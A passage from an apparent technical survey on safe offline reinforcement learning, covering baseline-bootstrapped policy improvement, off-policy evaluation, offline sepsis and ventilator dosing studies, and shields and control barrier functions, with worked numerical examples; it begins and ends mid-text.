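Another approach limits where the new policy may differ from the baseline policy. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action appears in each state in the old data. If the count is below a threshold, their algorithm, SPIBB, copies the baseline policy's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

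Suppose the records contain one state 100 times, and the baseline gave one unit of insulin 70 times, two units 25 times and three units 5 times. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB still gives three units 5 per cent of the time. The other 95 per cent goes to one or two units, whichever has the higher estimated value.

The new policy therefore keeps a rare action even if the few records of it look bad. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can reduce the probability of rare actions but cannot raise it. This variant has no proof of safety, yet it was usually safer and better in their experiments, probably because the baselines had good reason to take those actions rarely. The advantage disappeared when random actions produced the data.

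They argue that SPIBB suits long tasks better than importance sampling does. They cite a result that importance sampling needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task, whereas the error in their own theorem grows linearly with it, for a fixed maximum total reward. But linear growth does not make the numbers small. To trust ordinary training without any fallback, an engineer would need this many records of every action in every state:

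N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ)

V is the largest possible total reward, ζ is the shortfall the engineer will accept, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. One of the paper's test tasks is a grid with 25 squares, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a total reward between 0 and 1. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is about 8 million.

Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 20 in their experiments on this grid. At that threshold, their theorem's bound on how far the new policy can fall short of the baseline is more than 100, while the largest possible reward on the task is 1. The theorem therefore offers no practical protection at that threshold, and the case for SPIBB depends on the experiments.

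Those experiments are fairly persuasive for small tasks. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and looked at the worst 1 per cent of the resulting policies. Ordinary training improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on estimates for actions recorded only once or twice. SPIBB performed at least as well as the baseline except with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. But on random problems with a poor baseline, ordinary training was as safe as SPIBB and achieved higher returns from small datasets. A neural-network version of SPIBB also improved on the baseline in a simulated helicopter task, including in the worst 10 per cent of runs when the threshold was at least 8.

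### Fitted value estimates

An engineer can also estimate a policy's value one step at a time instead of weighting whole trajectories. *Q-MMR* (2026) describes *fitted Q evaluation* as the standard way to do this with a neural network or another flexible model. Le and colleagues' offline method uses it to estimate cost. As in the critic training described earlier, the engineer repeatedly fits value estimates to targets calculated from single records. Here the engineer fits them by least squares, and each target uses the new policy's next action instead of the highest-valued one. The final estimate is the average value of the new policy's first action over the recorded starting states.

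The method avoids multiplying 20 ratios together. It can also use a record from one patient to help evaluate an episode that started with another patient, so it gets much more out of the same data.

The drawback of fitted Q evaluation is bias. If the new policy takes an action that the records never contain in that state, importance sampling has no trajectory to weight, so it estimates too low a reward and the candidate will probably fail the test. Fitted Q evaluation instead extrapolates and may rate the action as safe. A bootstrap interval will not reveal this mistake and can be narrow yet exclude the true value, because none of the resampled datasets contains the action either.

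*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (Van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) points out that the repeated fitting may fail to converge, even with more data and a model that can represent the true values. The usual convergence proofs also require the model to represent every intermediate target, which is hard to check. The paper proposes weighting each record by how often the new policy would visit that state and action. This restores convergence in theory, but the engineer has to estimate the weights, which again requires the old data to cover the states and actions the new policy would visit.

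A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the fitted value and uses importance weights only to correct that value's errors. For a single decision, suppose the fitted value is 0.7 for every action, the recorded reward is 0.8 and the weight is 1.5. The estimate is then 0.7 + 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.85. If the behaviour probabilities are known, the estimate is correct on average even when the fitted value is poor, and a better fit reduces the effect of the weights. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this estimator and report that its mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. But a lower typical error does not by itself give a tighter guarantee, because a large weight can still multiply a large error.

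Other methods build the interval itself from a model. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) learns models of the environment from resampled data and runs the new policy in them. It needed far less data than importance sampling on two test tasks, but its bounds are only approximate. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) searches for the lowest and highest values given by any value function consistent with the data. To keep the search manageable, it considers only functions up to a set complexity, so the method requires the true value function to be among them.

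This suggests using fitted estimates to find a good candidate policy and importance sampling for the final test. When episodes are long, however, almost any policy that differs much from the old one will fail that test. An engineer who then relies on a fitted estimate instead is assuming the fitted model is accurate, regardless of the estimate's stated confidence level.

### Hi-CoLA, a certificate for a bus service

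*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to flexible bus routes, where a bus follows a fixed line but may detour to collect passengers who have requested it. The policy decides at certain stops whether to detour. The reward is the number of passengers served, and a poor decision reduces ridership but does not endanger lives. Kang and colleagues call the result a "deploy-or-not certificate" relative to the current policy.

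The certificate uses the clipped bound from the 2015 paper with δ = 0.1. That bound is slow to calculate. It is also hard to optimise, because a small change in the policy makes no difference to a trajectory that has already reached the ceiling. Hi-CoLA therefore trains a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters. For training data, it makes many slightly altered copies of the current policy, discards any whose action probabilities differ too much from the original, and calculates the bound for the rest. Hi-CoLA then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted bound, and stops when the policy reaches the permitted distance from the original. The operator deploys the result, collects new data and repeats the process.

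Kang and colleagues compared Hi-CoLA with three ordinary offline algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3+BC) and with Daedalus, the repeated version of the 2015 method. The simulated route had five fixed stops and four optional ones. The table gives the average number of passengers per hour in the worst 5 per cent of results, first with data from a simple rule and then with data from a policy that made detours at random:

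| Policy | Data from a simple rule | Data from random detours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current policy | 57.1 | 53.6 |
| Daedalus | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| TD3+BC | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| IQL | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| CQL | 62.0 | 55.7 |
| Hi-CoLA | 63.5 | 63.4 |

Hi-CoLA had the best result both times and hardly depended on the quality of the starting policy. Its advantage over Daedalus is striking because both use δ = 0.1, but they do not offer the same protection. Daedalus calculates the bound on test trajectories before it accepts a policy, whereas Kang and colleagues describe no such final test for Hi-CoLA. Hi-CoLA searches for the policy with the highest predicted bound, and such a search tends to find policies whose bound the network overestimates, just as offline training tends to find actions whose value is overestimated. The 90 per cent confidence level applies to a bound calculated for one policy fixed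 in advance, so it does not carry over to the policy the search selects. Calculating the real bound once on fresh trajectories would fix this with little extra work. Repeated deployment also needs a correction, since at δ = 0.1 the bound on the chance of at least one bad update reaches 100 per cent after ten updates.

Kang and colleagues also modelled a real bus route through a medical district in Chicago, using a detailed traffic simulator, but no bus in Chicago has run under the policy. The starting policy stayed on the fixed route 99 per cent of the time, and performance rose steadily during training. The permitted distance between the old and new policies matters here because, if a new policy made the detour half the time, each recorded detour would multiply a trajectory's weight by 0.5/0.01 = 50, and two detours would multiply it by 2,500.

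### When the current policy is itself unsafe

Most of these methods guarantee that the new policy will probably be no worse than the old one. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe. If the current insulin policy causes eight hours of low blood sugar a month and the limit is two, a new policy that causes seven is an improvement but still unacceptable. A guarantee on reward alone is weaker still, since the new policy could earn more reward and cause ten hours of low blood sugar.

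Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, bound cost as well as reward by requiring the new policy to be no worse than the baseline on each objective separately. In their importance-sampling version, each of d objectives has its own bound with an error probability of δ/d, so the probability of any error is at most δ. They tested this and a SPIBB version on 100 random grids with pits to avoid and a goal to reach. With δ = 0.1, both versions kept the failure rate on either objective below 10 per cent at every dataset size, provided that the SPIBB version could not depart too far from the baseline. An ordinary algorithm that maximised a weighted sum of the objectives failed often, however much data it had. They also tried the method on hospital records of sepsis treatment, where they had to use off-policy estimates instead of real outcomes.

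This still compares the new policy with the old one, but Satija and colleagues note that the same reasoning can enforce a fixed limit. Suppose the baseline causes at most 3 low hours a month, the model predicts that the new policy will cause 1.5 fewer, and the error in that prediction is at most 0.4. The new policy then causes at most 3 − 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, which is within a limit of 2. If the error could be 0.6, the figure would be 2.1 and the algorithm should return no solution. The 2015 method can do the same, because the user is free to set the minimum at an absolute standard instead of the old policy's performance. So the objection applies to how people usually set the threshold, and the mathematics does not stand in the way. (Galesloot and colleagues' own answer is to combine SPIBB with a shield.)

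A fixed limit is much harder to certify, however. An unsafe baseline has to change a lot to become safe, and large changes produce large weights that make the bounds useless. Rare harms also require a lot of data. Certifying at most one accident in a million episodes with the clipped bound at δ = 0.05 takes about 8.6 million accident-free episodes, even if every weight is 1.

The algorithm will therefore often return no solution, and the old policy stays in use. This result means only that the algorithm cannot certify a replacement from the records. Keeping the old policy is a sensible default if it is safe. If it is not, patients go on having eight low hours a month until somebody collects better data or changes the treatment on other grounds.

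## What offline evidence has shown for sepsis treatment

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of death in hospital at about 10 to 30 per cent, and at over 40 per cent in some cases of septic shock, the most severe form. Intensive care doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Fluids usually help at first, but too much fluid is risky, and the right doses for a particular patient are very uncertain.

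Doctors adjust both doses repeatedly over several days, and each dose affects the patient's condition at the next decision. Nobody can ethically experiment with doses on critically ill patients, so researchers train and test policies on hospital records. Many use MIMIC-III, a public database from one academic hospital in Boston, and divide each stay into four-hour steps.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

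The best-known of these policies is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed using the records of about 96,000 patients to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses.

That pattern could appear even if the recommendations were no better than the doctors' decisions. Patients who respond well to treatment tend to get ordinary doses, which a policy trained on the records will often recommend too. Deteriorating patients get unusual doses, so the doses would differ most from the recommendations in the patients who were already most likely to die.

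*Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) summarises a critique by Gottesman and colleagues, who used sepsis as their example. They argued that estimates of a treatment policy could be misleading because of the choice of state variables, the high variance of importance sampling or mishandled confounders, which are factors that influence both the treatment and the outcome.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that even a policy of never treating critical patients can score well. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are stable and survive, while 200 become critical and half of them die. Doctors treat every critical patient, so a policy that copies them for stable patients but never treats critical ones gives all 200 critical trajectories a weight of zero. If the estimate divides by the sum of the weights, it counts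 only the 800 survivors and puts survival at 100 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under the doctors. Dividing by all 1,000 patients would give 80 per cent, which is why the cautious bounds described earlier divide this way.

### A 78 per cent reduction in estimated mortality

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, present a method called OGSRL. It limits the states that a policy may reach as well as the doses it may give, because a series of familiar doses can still take a patient into a condition that the records do not cover. Training has three stages:

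1. A classifier, the "guardian", learns the smallest region that contains nearly all the recorded combinations of state and dose.
2. A model learns from the records how patients' conditions change after each dose.
3. An algorithm trains a policy inside that model. It maximises reward while limiting both the expected time outside the region and a set of physiological costs, such as the risk of low blood pressure.

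Yan and colleagues prove that the policy stays inside the recorded region for a chosen number of steps with high probability. The guarantee covers how familiar the treatment is and does not extend to patient survival. It applies to a guardian built from polynomials, but the experiments used other classifiers. The preprint's sample-size formula probably contains an error. With δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01 between the theorem's two coverage levels, the formula requires only 13 records, while Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000.

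Another theorem limits the error in the model's predicted reward and cost. The bound includes this term:

√(ln(1/δ) / (N h^(2n+m)))

N is the number of records, n is the number of state variables, m is the number of drugs, and h is the width over which the model smooths the data. With ten state variables, two drugs, h = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, keeping this term below 0.1 requires about 1.3 billion records, which is more than any intensive-care database contains.

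Yan and colleagues report that their method, OGSRL, earned 51 per cent more reward than the clinicians' decisions on MIMIC-III and reduced estimated mortality by 78 per cent. A reduction of that size would lower a mortality rate of 20 per cent to 4.4 per cent. But no patient received OGSRL's doses, so the reduction has not been observed in practice.

*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes one way to estimate mortality under a new treatment policy. Researchers group recorded patients by expected total reward and calculate the share of each group that died, which gives a curve relating reward to mortality. They then estimate the new policy's reward from the records and use the curve to convert it into a mortality rate. If they overestimate the reward, they underestimate deaths. The method also assumes that the curve, which is based on patients treated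 by doctors, still holds under the new policy.

OGSRL's guardian reduces the risk of extrapolating to unfamiliar doses but, like the coverage checks described earlier, it cannot detect confounding.

### Estimates that depend on very few patients

The records often contain little information about the policy under test. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated a language-model policy on held-out records from 500 patients, but the effective sample size was 1.9 patients. The patients' weights averaged 1, but the largest was 333, so one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. This happened even though Lee et al. capped extreme ratios, which affected 47 per cent of the steps.

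Lee et al. note that this effective sample size does not test fitted Q evaluation, which does not multiply weights along a trajectory. But fitted Q evaluation can still be misleading. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) studied drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. It relied on fitted Q evaluation because importance sampling had an effective sample size of only 0.21 per cent. The learned policy appeared to improve on doctors by 0.0069 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0001 to 0.014), and adding a reward for an intermediate outcome raised the estimate to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The paper attributes the apparent improvement to confounding, and some of its other analyses gave negative estimates.

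The same paper compared fitted Q evaluation with the shortcut of reading a policy's value directly from the critic used to train it. Over about 450 training runs, the shortcut gave estimates 5 to 131 times larger than fitted Q evaluation did.

Sepsis results also depend heavily on choices researchers make before training. *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied greatly with the evaluation metric and with the definition of states, actions and rewards, and random treatment sometimes scored higher than a learned policy. A single favourable comparison on MIMIC-III is therefore weak evidence, even before considering confounders.

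### Copying the withdrawal of care

*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says that doctors' decisions in MIMIC-III probably used information that the database does not record. Ren and Liao's *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines one example, which is that doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care. Such patients often have high blood lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen. The records can therefore associate rising lactate with falling doses, although guidelines recommend more treatment. Ren and Liao had no labels that separated these decisions from ordinary dose reductions.

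One study trained two policies on MIMIC-III. MedDT imitates doctors and takes their earlier doses as an input. HCT-RL, the study's own design, does not receive earlier doses, gives less weight to common actions and uses a conservative critic. MedDT did better on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was 65.3, compared with 63.4.

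Ren and Liao then raised the lactate values in the test records in 15 steps and left everything else unchanged. HCT-RL increased treatment by about 10 per cent, while MedDT reduced it by about 15 per cent before partly reversing the reduction at the highest values. They call MedDT's failure "toxic mimicry", meaning that a policy copies a harmful pattern from the records.

Another test lowered blood pressure, first alone and then together with a faster heart rate and higher lactate. HCT-RL increased vasopressors more steeply in the second case, as a doctor should, while MedDT's response was nearly the same in both. On the newer MIMIC-IV database, MedDT even recommended lower doses for the sicker patients.

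These tests show that a policy can score well and still respond to illness in the wrong direction. They are weaker evidence that comfort care caused this. The lactate test measured fluids and vasopressors together, so the drop could have come from fluids. It also created unusual patients, with lactate up to five standard deviations above the mean and no other change. Ren and Liao reported the test for one training run of each policy and did not repeat it on MIMIC-IV. The difference in estimated value was also small (1.9), with reported margins of ±1.1 for MedDT and ±0.8 for HCT-RL.

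Ren and Liao describe the tests as a screen that a policy should pass before clinical trials, not as proof that it helps patients. The screen needs only old records and a guideline on which way the dose should change, so a hospital could run it cheaply.

Researchers can check the estimates more directly in a simulator by running the policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag did this with simulated sepsis patients. Off-policy estimates of a learned policy's performance were too high, and the policy performed poorly when they ran it. *Challenges* cites the result to illustrate errors from unobserved confounders and limited data.

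### A filter that changes one decision in five

A designer can also write treatment guidelines into the system as rules. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) took four constraints from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. They trained a policy with a variant of constraints penalized Q-learning, then added a filter that checks each action before it is carried out. They tested it on ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that other researchers built from MIMIC-III.

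The trained policy violated the constraints 22.88 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the methods compared. The filter reduced that rate to 0.41 per cent and changed about 21 per cent of the policy's decisions.

After training, the policy therefore still did not follow the guidelines reliably. If each decision independently had a 21 per cent chance of being corrected, only about 9 per cent of patients would get through ten decisions without a correction. The filter enforces the same guidelines that the violation rate measures, so a rate near zero mainly shows that the filter works as intended. It does not show that the replacement doses are better for patients.

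Zhang and Mi report 78.4 per cent survival for the trained policy. A policy with a fifth of its decisions changed is effectively a different policy, so it needs its own survival estimate. Both estimates would come from a benchmark built on the same hospital records, so any confounding in those records could affect both.

### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may later add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), the largest of the medical studies on shock, covers only when to start vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records from 3,608 patients in California to train a policy that decides each hour whether to start the drug, and tested it on records from 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

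The policy would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31 per cent. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the policy (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 27 per cent). For example, if 41 per cent of patients died when decisions differed, odds 19 per cent lower would mean that about 36 per cent died when they agreed.

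This effect is more believable than a 78 per cent reduction. The study also covered many hospitals, and a choice between starting and waiting is easier to compare than a continuous range of doses. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for associations that should not exist, such as one between agreement with the policy and whether a death fell in an odd- or even-numbered time block, and found no significant association.

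However, the result depended on how the researchers set up the problem. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. The E-value was 1.46, which means that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both agreement and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. The model did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either might have an effect of that size. The apparent improvement in the stroke study had a much higher E-value, 4.70.

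Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor, told CHEST Physician that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do (*Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*). She took it as support for the existing guidelines, which already favour earlier vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before bedside use.

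### Ventilator settings tested on virtual patients

Mechanical ventilation poses a similar problem because doctors repeatedly adjust pressure and oxygen, and poor settings can injure the lungs. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the records of 11,585 patients, then tested the policies on 98 "digital twins", simulated patients whose heart and lung characteristics came from ranges calibrated on real patients in Aachen. The policies had to keep oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure within safe limits.

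| Policy | Estimated value from records | Safety targets met in the twins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

BCQ and DeepVent both scored well above the clinicians on the records, but they met the safety targets less often than the clinicians did in the simulator. DeepVent scored higher than BCQ on the records but lower in the simulator. An engineer who trusted the scores from the records would have replaced the clinicians' policy with a worse one, at least for these virtual patients.

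T-CQL, which Yu and colleagues developed, did best on both measures. However, its advantage over the clinicians in the simulator was only four virtual patients, as the percentages correspond to 47 and 43 of the 98 twins. Some disagreement between the two measures is unsurprising because the value from records depends mainly on survival, severity of illness and pressure on the lungs, while the simulator test checks gas exchange and airway pressure. Neither measures deaths among real patients under the new policy.

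### Tests on current patients

Researchers have begun to test the AI Clinician in hospitals. MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes a study in "shadow mode" at two trusts in Britain's National Health Service. The system used current patients' data to produce recommendations, which the doctors on duty did not see. Such a study can reveal software faults and dangerous recommendations, but not what would happen to a patient who received the recommended dose.

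A follow-up study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, planned to run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with 64 participants including doctors, to test feasibility before a large randomised trial. It planned to exclude patients who were not to receive full treatment, such as those for whom doctors had ruled out vasopressors. Excluding similar patients from the training data would remove some of the comfort-care cases that concern Ren and Liao, if the hospital recorded the decisions to limit treatment.

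The planned completion date was June 2023. Imperial College London last updated the registry entry in February 2023, and its status is now "unknown". There appear to be no published results from XP2, and no published trial in which a learned policy set fluid or vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis.

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds some prospective evaluations in medicine, but few. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Jafar and colleagues report clinical results for a reinforcement learning system that advises people on daily insulin injections. Prospective tests of learned dosing advice are therefore possible, but results in diabetes are weak evidence about septic shock.

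A trial would also have to test how doctors use the advice. In *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical-care physicians to make treatment decisions for six written cases. The physicians' decisions moved towards the AI advice but did not change significantly in quality. Doctors may therefore not reliably reject bad recommendations.

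A trial needs more patients to detect a smaller benefit. If mortality fell from 41 to 36 per cent, roughly the OVISS estimate, a trial would need about 3,000 patients for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If it fell from 20 to 4.4 per cent, as OGSRL's estimate would imply, a trial would need about 130 for the same chance.

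## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

The filter that Zhang and Mi added to their sepsis policy is a simple shield, which checks each action before it takes effect and changes any that break a rule. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that a shield does not depend on the policy it protects. An engineer can therefore prove properties of the shielded system without analysing the neural network that proposes the actions. The proof depends on the information the shield has about the system.

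### Three ways to block an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by what they do with an unsafe action. For example, an insulin policy might give one unit with 30 per cent probability, two with 20 per cent and four with 50 per cent, at a time when any dose above 2.5 units is unsafe.

*Masking* removes the four-unit dose before the policy chooses and rescales the other probabilities, so the policy gives one unit 60 per cent of the time and two units 40 per cent. *Replacement* acts after the policy chooses. If the policy chooses four units, the shield substitutes a backup action, such as no insulin. *Projection* also acts after the choice, but substitutes the nearest safe action, here 2.5 units.

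Replacement, masking and projection all need a test that accepts an action only if every outcome the model allows is safe and leaves a safe action for the next step. The test may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Replacement has the fewest other requirements, since it tests only the proposed action and needs only one backup that is known to be safe. Masking needs the test result for every available action, which is easy to get with five possible doses but hard when the dose can take any value. Projection needs safety conditions that an optimiser can handle and a way to measure the distance between actions, which is obvious for doses but not for actions like "brake" and "turn left".

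The choice also affects training. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Changing the action after the agent chooses it works with any algorithm but can bias what the algorithm learns, for example if it attributes the result of giving no dose to the four-unit dose.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three forms on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All three prevented every violation, while the unshielded policies still had some after training converged. On the drone, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution, and moving an action to the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions at the next step. Subtracting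 a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened improved replacement and projection. Both systems are small and have known equations of motion, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

### Computing a shield from recorded data

Galesloot and colleagues compute a shield for systems whose equations nobody has, provided that the numbers of states and actions are finite. The engineer lists the unsafe states, the target states and every state that each action could lead to. The records supply the probabilities. The method has four steps:

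1. It estimates the probability of each transition and uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around it. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a model with a range for each probability instead of a single value.
2. For each action, it calculates the worst-case chance of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one.
3. It blocks the action unless that chance is above 1 − θ, where θ is the largest risk the engineer will accept.
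4. It removes the blocked actions from the baseline policy and then improves the policy with SPIBB, which departs from the baseline only where there are enough records.

The calculation in step 2 works backwards from the end of the task. Let V(s) be 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. For every other state:

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = min over probabilities T within the intervals of Σ T(s′) V(s′)

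The minimum corresponds to the least favourable probabilities the intervals allow, and the maximum corresponds to the policy then acting as safely as it can. The algorithm repeats both updates until the values stop changing.

Step 4 corrects a weakness of plain SPIBB, which kept the baseline's 5 per cent chance of giving three units in the earlier example. If the shield blocks that dose, the method splits the 5 per cent equally between one unit and two units. Their probabilities rise from 70 and 25 per cent to 72.5 and 27.5 per cent, and SPIBB starts from these probabilities.

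### How many observations the intervals need

The half-width of each interval is:

√(ln(2/δ_T) / (2N))

N is the number of times that action was taken in that state in the records, and δ_T is the allowed probability that the interval misses the true value. Galesloot and colleagues set the allowed error for the whole model to 0.1 and divide it equally among the possible transitions, so δ_T is 0.0001 for a system with 1,000 transitions.

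With that δ_T, 1,000 observations give a half-width of 0.07. A half-width of 0.01 requires about 50,000, because making the interval seven times narrower takes about 49 times the data. Increasing the confidence takes much less additional data. Reducing δ_T a hundredfold, to 0.000001, raises the requirement from about 50,000 to about 73,000.

Suppose an action led to the target in 950 of 1,000 records and to an unsafe state in the other 50. The estimated risk is 5 per cent and the worst-case risk is 12 per cent, so the shield permits the action if θ is 0.2 but blocks it if θ is 0.1. With about 2,000 records in the same proportions, the shield would also permit the action at 0.1. With only 100, the worst-case risk would be 27 per cent, and the shield would block the action at both thresholds.

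With fewer than five records, the half-width exceeds 1, so the interval includes every possible probability and doesn't help. The shield then has only the engineer's list of possible transitions. It can still permit an action that leads away from every unsafe state and block one that might lead into danger, so on small datasets much of the protection probably comes from the list. The shield therefore depends heavily on the list being complete. If the engineer leaves out a transition, such as a pump sticking open, the model gives it a probability of exactly zero.

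Hoeffding's inequality also gives loose bounds for rare events. If 1,000 records contain no unsafe outcome, its upper bound on the risk is still 7 per cent, whereas an exact binomial calculation at the same confidence gives less than 1 per cent. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals exist and say they chose Hoeffding's for simplicity.

### Results on four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four simulated tasks. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each dataset size and recorded the average reward and the average of the ten worst runs. Unsafe states had a negative reward and all other states had a reward of zero or more, so a negative average means a policy sometimes entered an unsafe state.

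| Task | States | Actions | θ | Result with the shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random systems with five traps | 50 | 4 | 0.2 | Average slightly below zero with little data |
| Wet Chicken: a boat near a waterfall | 26 | 5 | 0.2 | Average stayed above zero |
| Frozen Lake: slippery ice with holes | 64 | 4 | 0.2 | Almost no policies with a negative reward |
| Pacman: a maze with two moving ghosts | 117,649 | 4 | 0.01 | Worst ten runs beat the unshielded average at every dataset size |

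The shield helped most when data were scarce. On Frozen Lake, neither the shielded nor the unshielded policies trained on small datasets reached the goal, but the shielded ones avoided falling into holes. With enough data, shielded and unshielded policies performed about equally well.

The theorem behind the shield is weaker than these results. With a probability of at least 90 per cent over the data, each permitted action leaves *some* way of continuing that reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 1 − θ, but the policy does not have to continue that way. Suppose one action goes straight to the target, while another has a 19 per cent chance of causing an accident and otherwise leaves the system where it was. With θ at 0.2, the shield permits the second action every time, because the first is still available afterwards. A policy that takes the second action ten times has only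 a 12 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. Galesloot and colleagues say that they ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable. Because θ limits only the risk of a single decision, engineers need a separate way to limit the risk over a whole episode.

### Control barrier functions

Cars, drones and robots move through a continuous range of states, so an engineer cannot list their transitions. The usual shield for them is a *control barrier function*, B(s), which is zero or positive in the states where the system must stay and negative elsewhere. (This is the opposite sign to the reachability value used earlier.) The filter permits an action only if B does not fall too fast:

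rate of change of B ≥ −κ × B

The constant κ sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. Far from the boundary, B is large and can fall quickly. At the boundary, B is zero and cannot fall further, so a system that starts inside never leaves.

The earlier car travels towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². A suitable B is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, d − v²/10. At 45 m from the wall, B is 5. If the car brakes at u m/s², B changes at a rate of −v(1 − u/5). With κ = 1 per second, the condition becomes 20(1 − u/5) ≤ 5, so the car must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more. If the policy proposes 4, the filter leaves it unchanged, and if it proposes 2, the filter raises it to 3.75. As B approaches zero, the required braking approaches the maximum of 5 m/s².

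This is a form of projection because the filter selects the permitted action closest to the proposed one. In many mechanical systems, the rate of change of B is a linear function of the action, so the search is a quadratic program, a standard problem that a computer can solve at every control step.

The difficult part is finding B. The car's function came from a formula for stopping distance, and it would be wrong on the wet road, which halves the braking force. For more complicated systems, a computer can calculate B on a grid of states, but Krasowski and colleagues describe a standard version of that calculation as infeasible beyond about four state variables.

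### Learning a barrier from records

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, train a neural network to estimate B from recorded data. The designer supplies a function ℓ(s) that is negative in failure states. For each record, with state s and next state s′, training moves B(s) towards this target:

(1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ × min(ℓ(s), B(s′))

A state therefore gets a low value if it is close to failure or if the next state has a low value. Like FISOR and FOCAL, the method learns only from recorded actions and gives more weight to the better outcomes.

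The filter also has to predict how an action will change B, so Tayal and colleagues fit a separate model of the system's motion to the same records. They use this model only when the policy runs, because training the barrier on the model's predictions would bring in actions that the records do not contain.

They tested the filter on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, with behaviour cloning to propose the actions. Each figure comes from 500 episodes and five random seeds:

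| Method | Safe episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning alone | 48.9% |
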